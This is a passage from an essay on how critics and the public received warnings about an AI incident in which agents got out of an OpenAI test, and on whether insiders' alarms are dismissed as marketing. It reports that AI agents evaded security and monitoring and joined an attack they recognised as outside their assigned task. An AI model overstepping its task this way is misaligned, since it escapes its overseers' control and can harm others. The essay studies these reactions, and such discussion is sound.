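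Hussain's article also reports a better argument from critics such as Abhi Kumar, the co-founder of an AI company, who thought the episode looked less like a machine "waking up" than like a failure to secure a test properly. OpenAI's security and monitoring clearly did fail, and when the company called the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world", it drew attention away from its own mistakes and towards the power of AI. But poor security explains only how the agents got out. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task, and a stronger barrier wouldn't have changed that. Hussain's chronology goes straight from the July disclosures to Coxon and omits Wijk and colleagues' report, the only one that addressed this behaviour.

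If the second explanation is right, people with nothing to sell should meet less suspicion. Coxon is an unusually good test case. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He had also written in his post that it was "not a marketing stunt". Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, which was weeks away from going public. According to Axios, it was Hubinger's post that people widely treated as either a communications blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

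That fits the prediction, but not everyone made the distinction. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the whole genre as "doomsday narratives". None of the three explanations predicts the writer Cal Newport's reaction. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he treated Coxon's claim as familiar but was shocked that people still working at Anthropic agreed with it. He apparently believed they meant what they said, and was angry with them for it.

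Many commentators suspected the warning was marketing, but it still spread, and senators from both sides took it seriously. Such suspicion may do more damage to research than to warnings. A frightened insider can persuade people by giving up a job and a fortune, but an evaluator who returns to the same company's offices for the next investigation can't make that sacrifice and has to rely on people reading the report.
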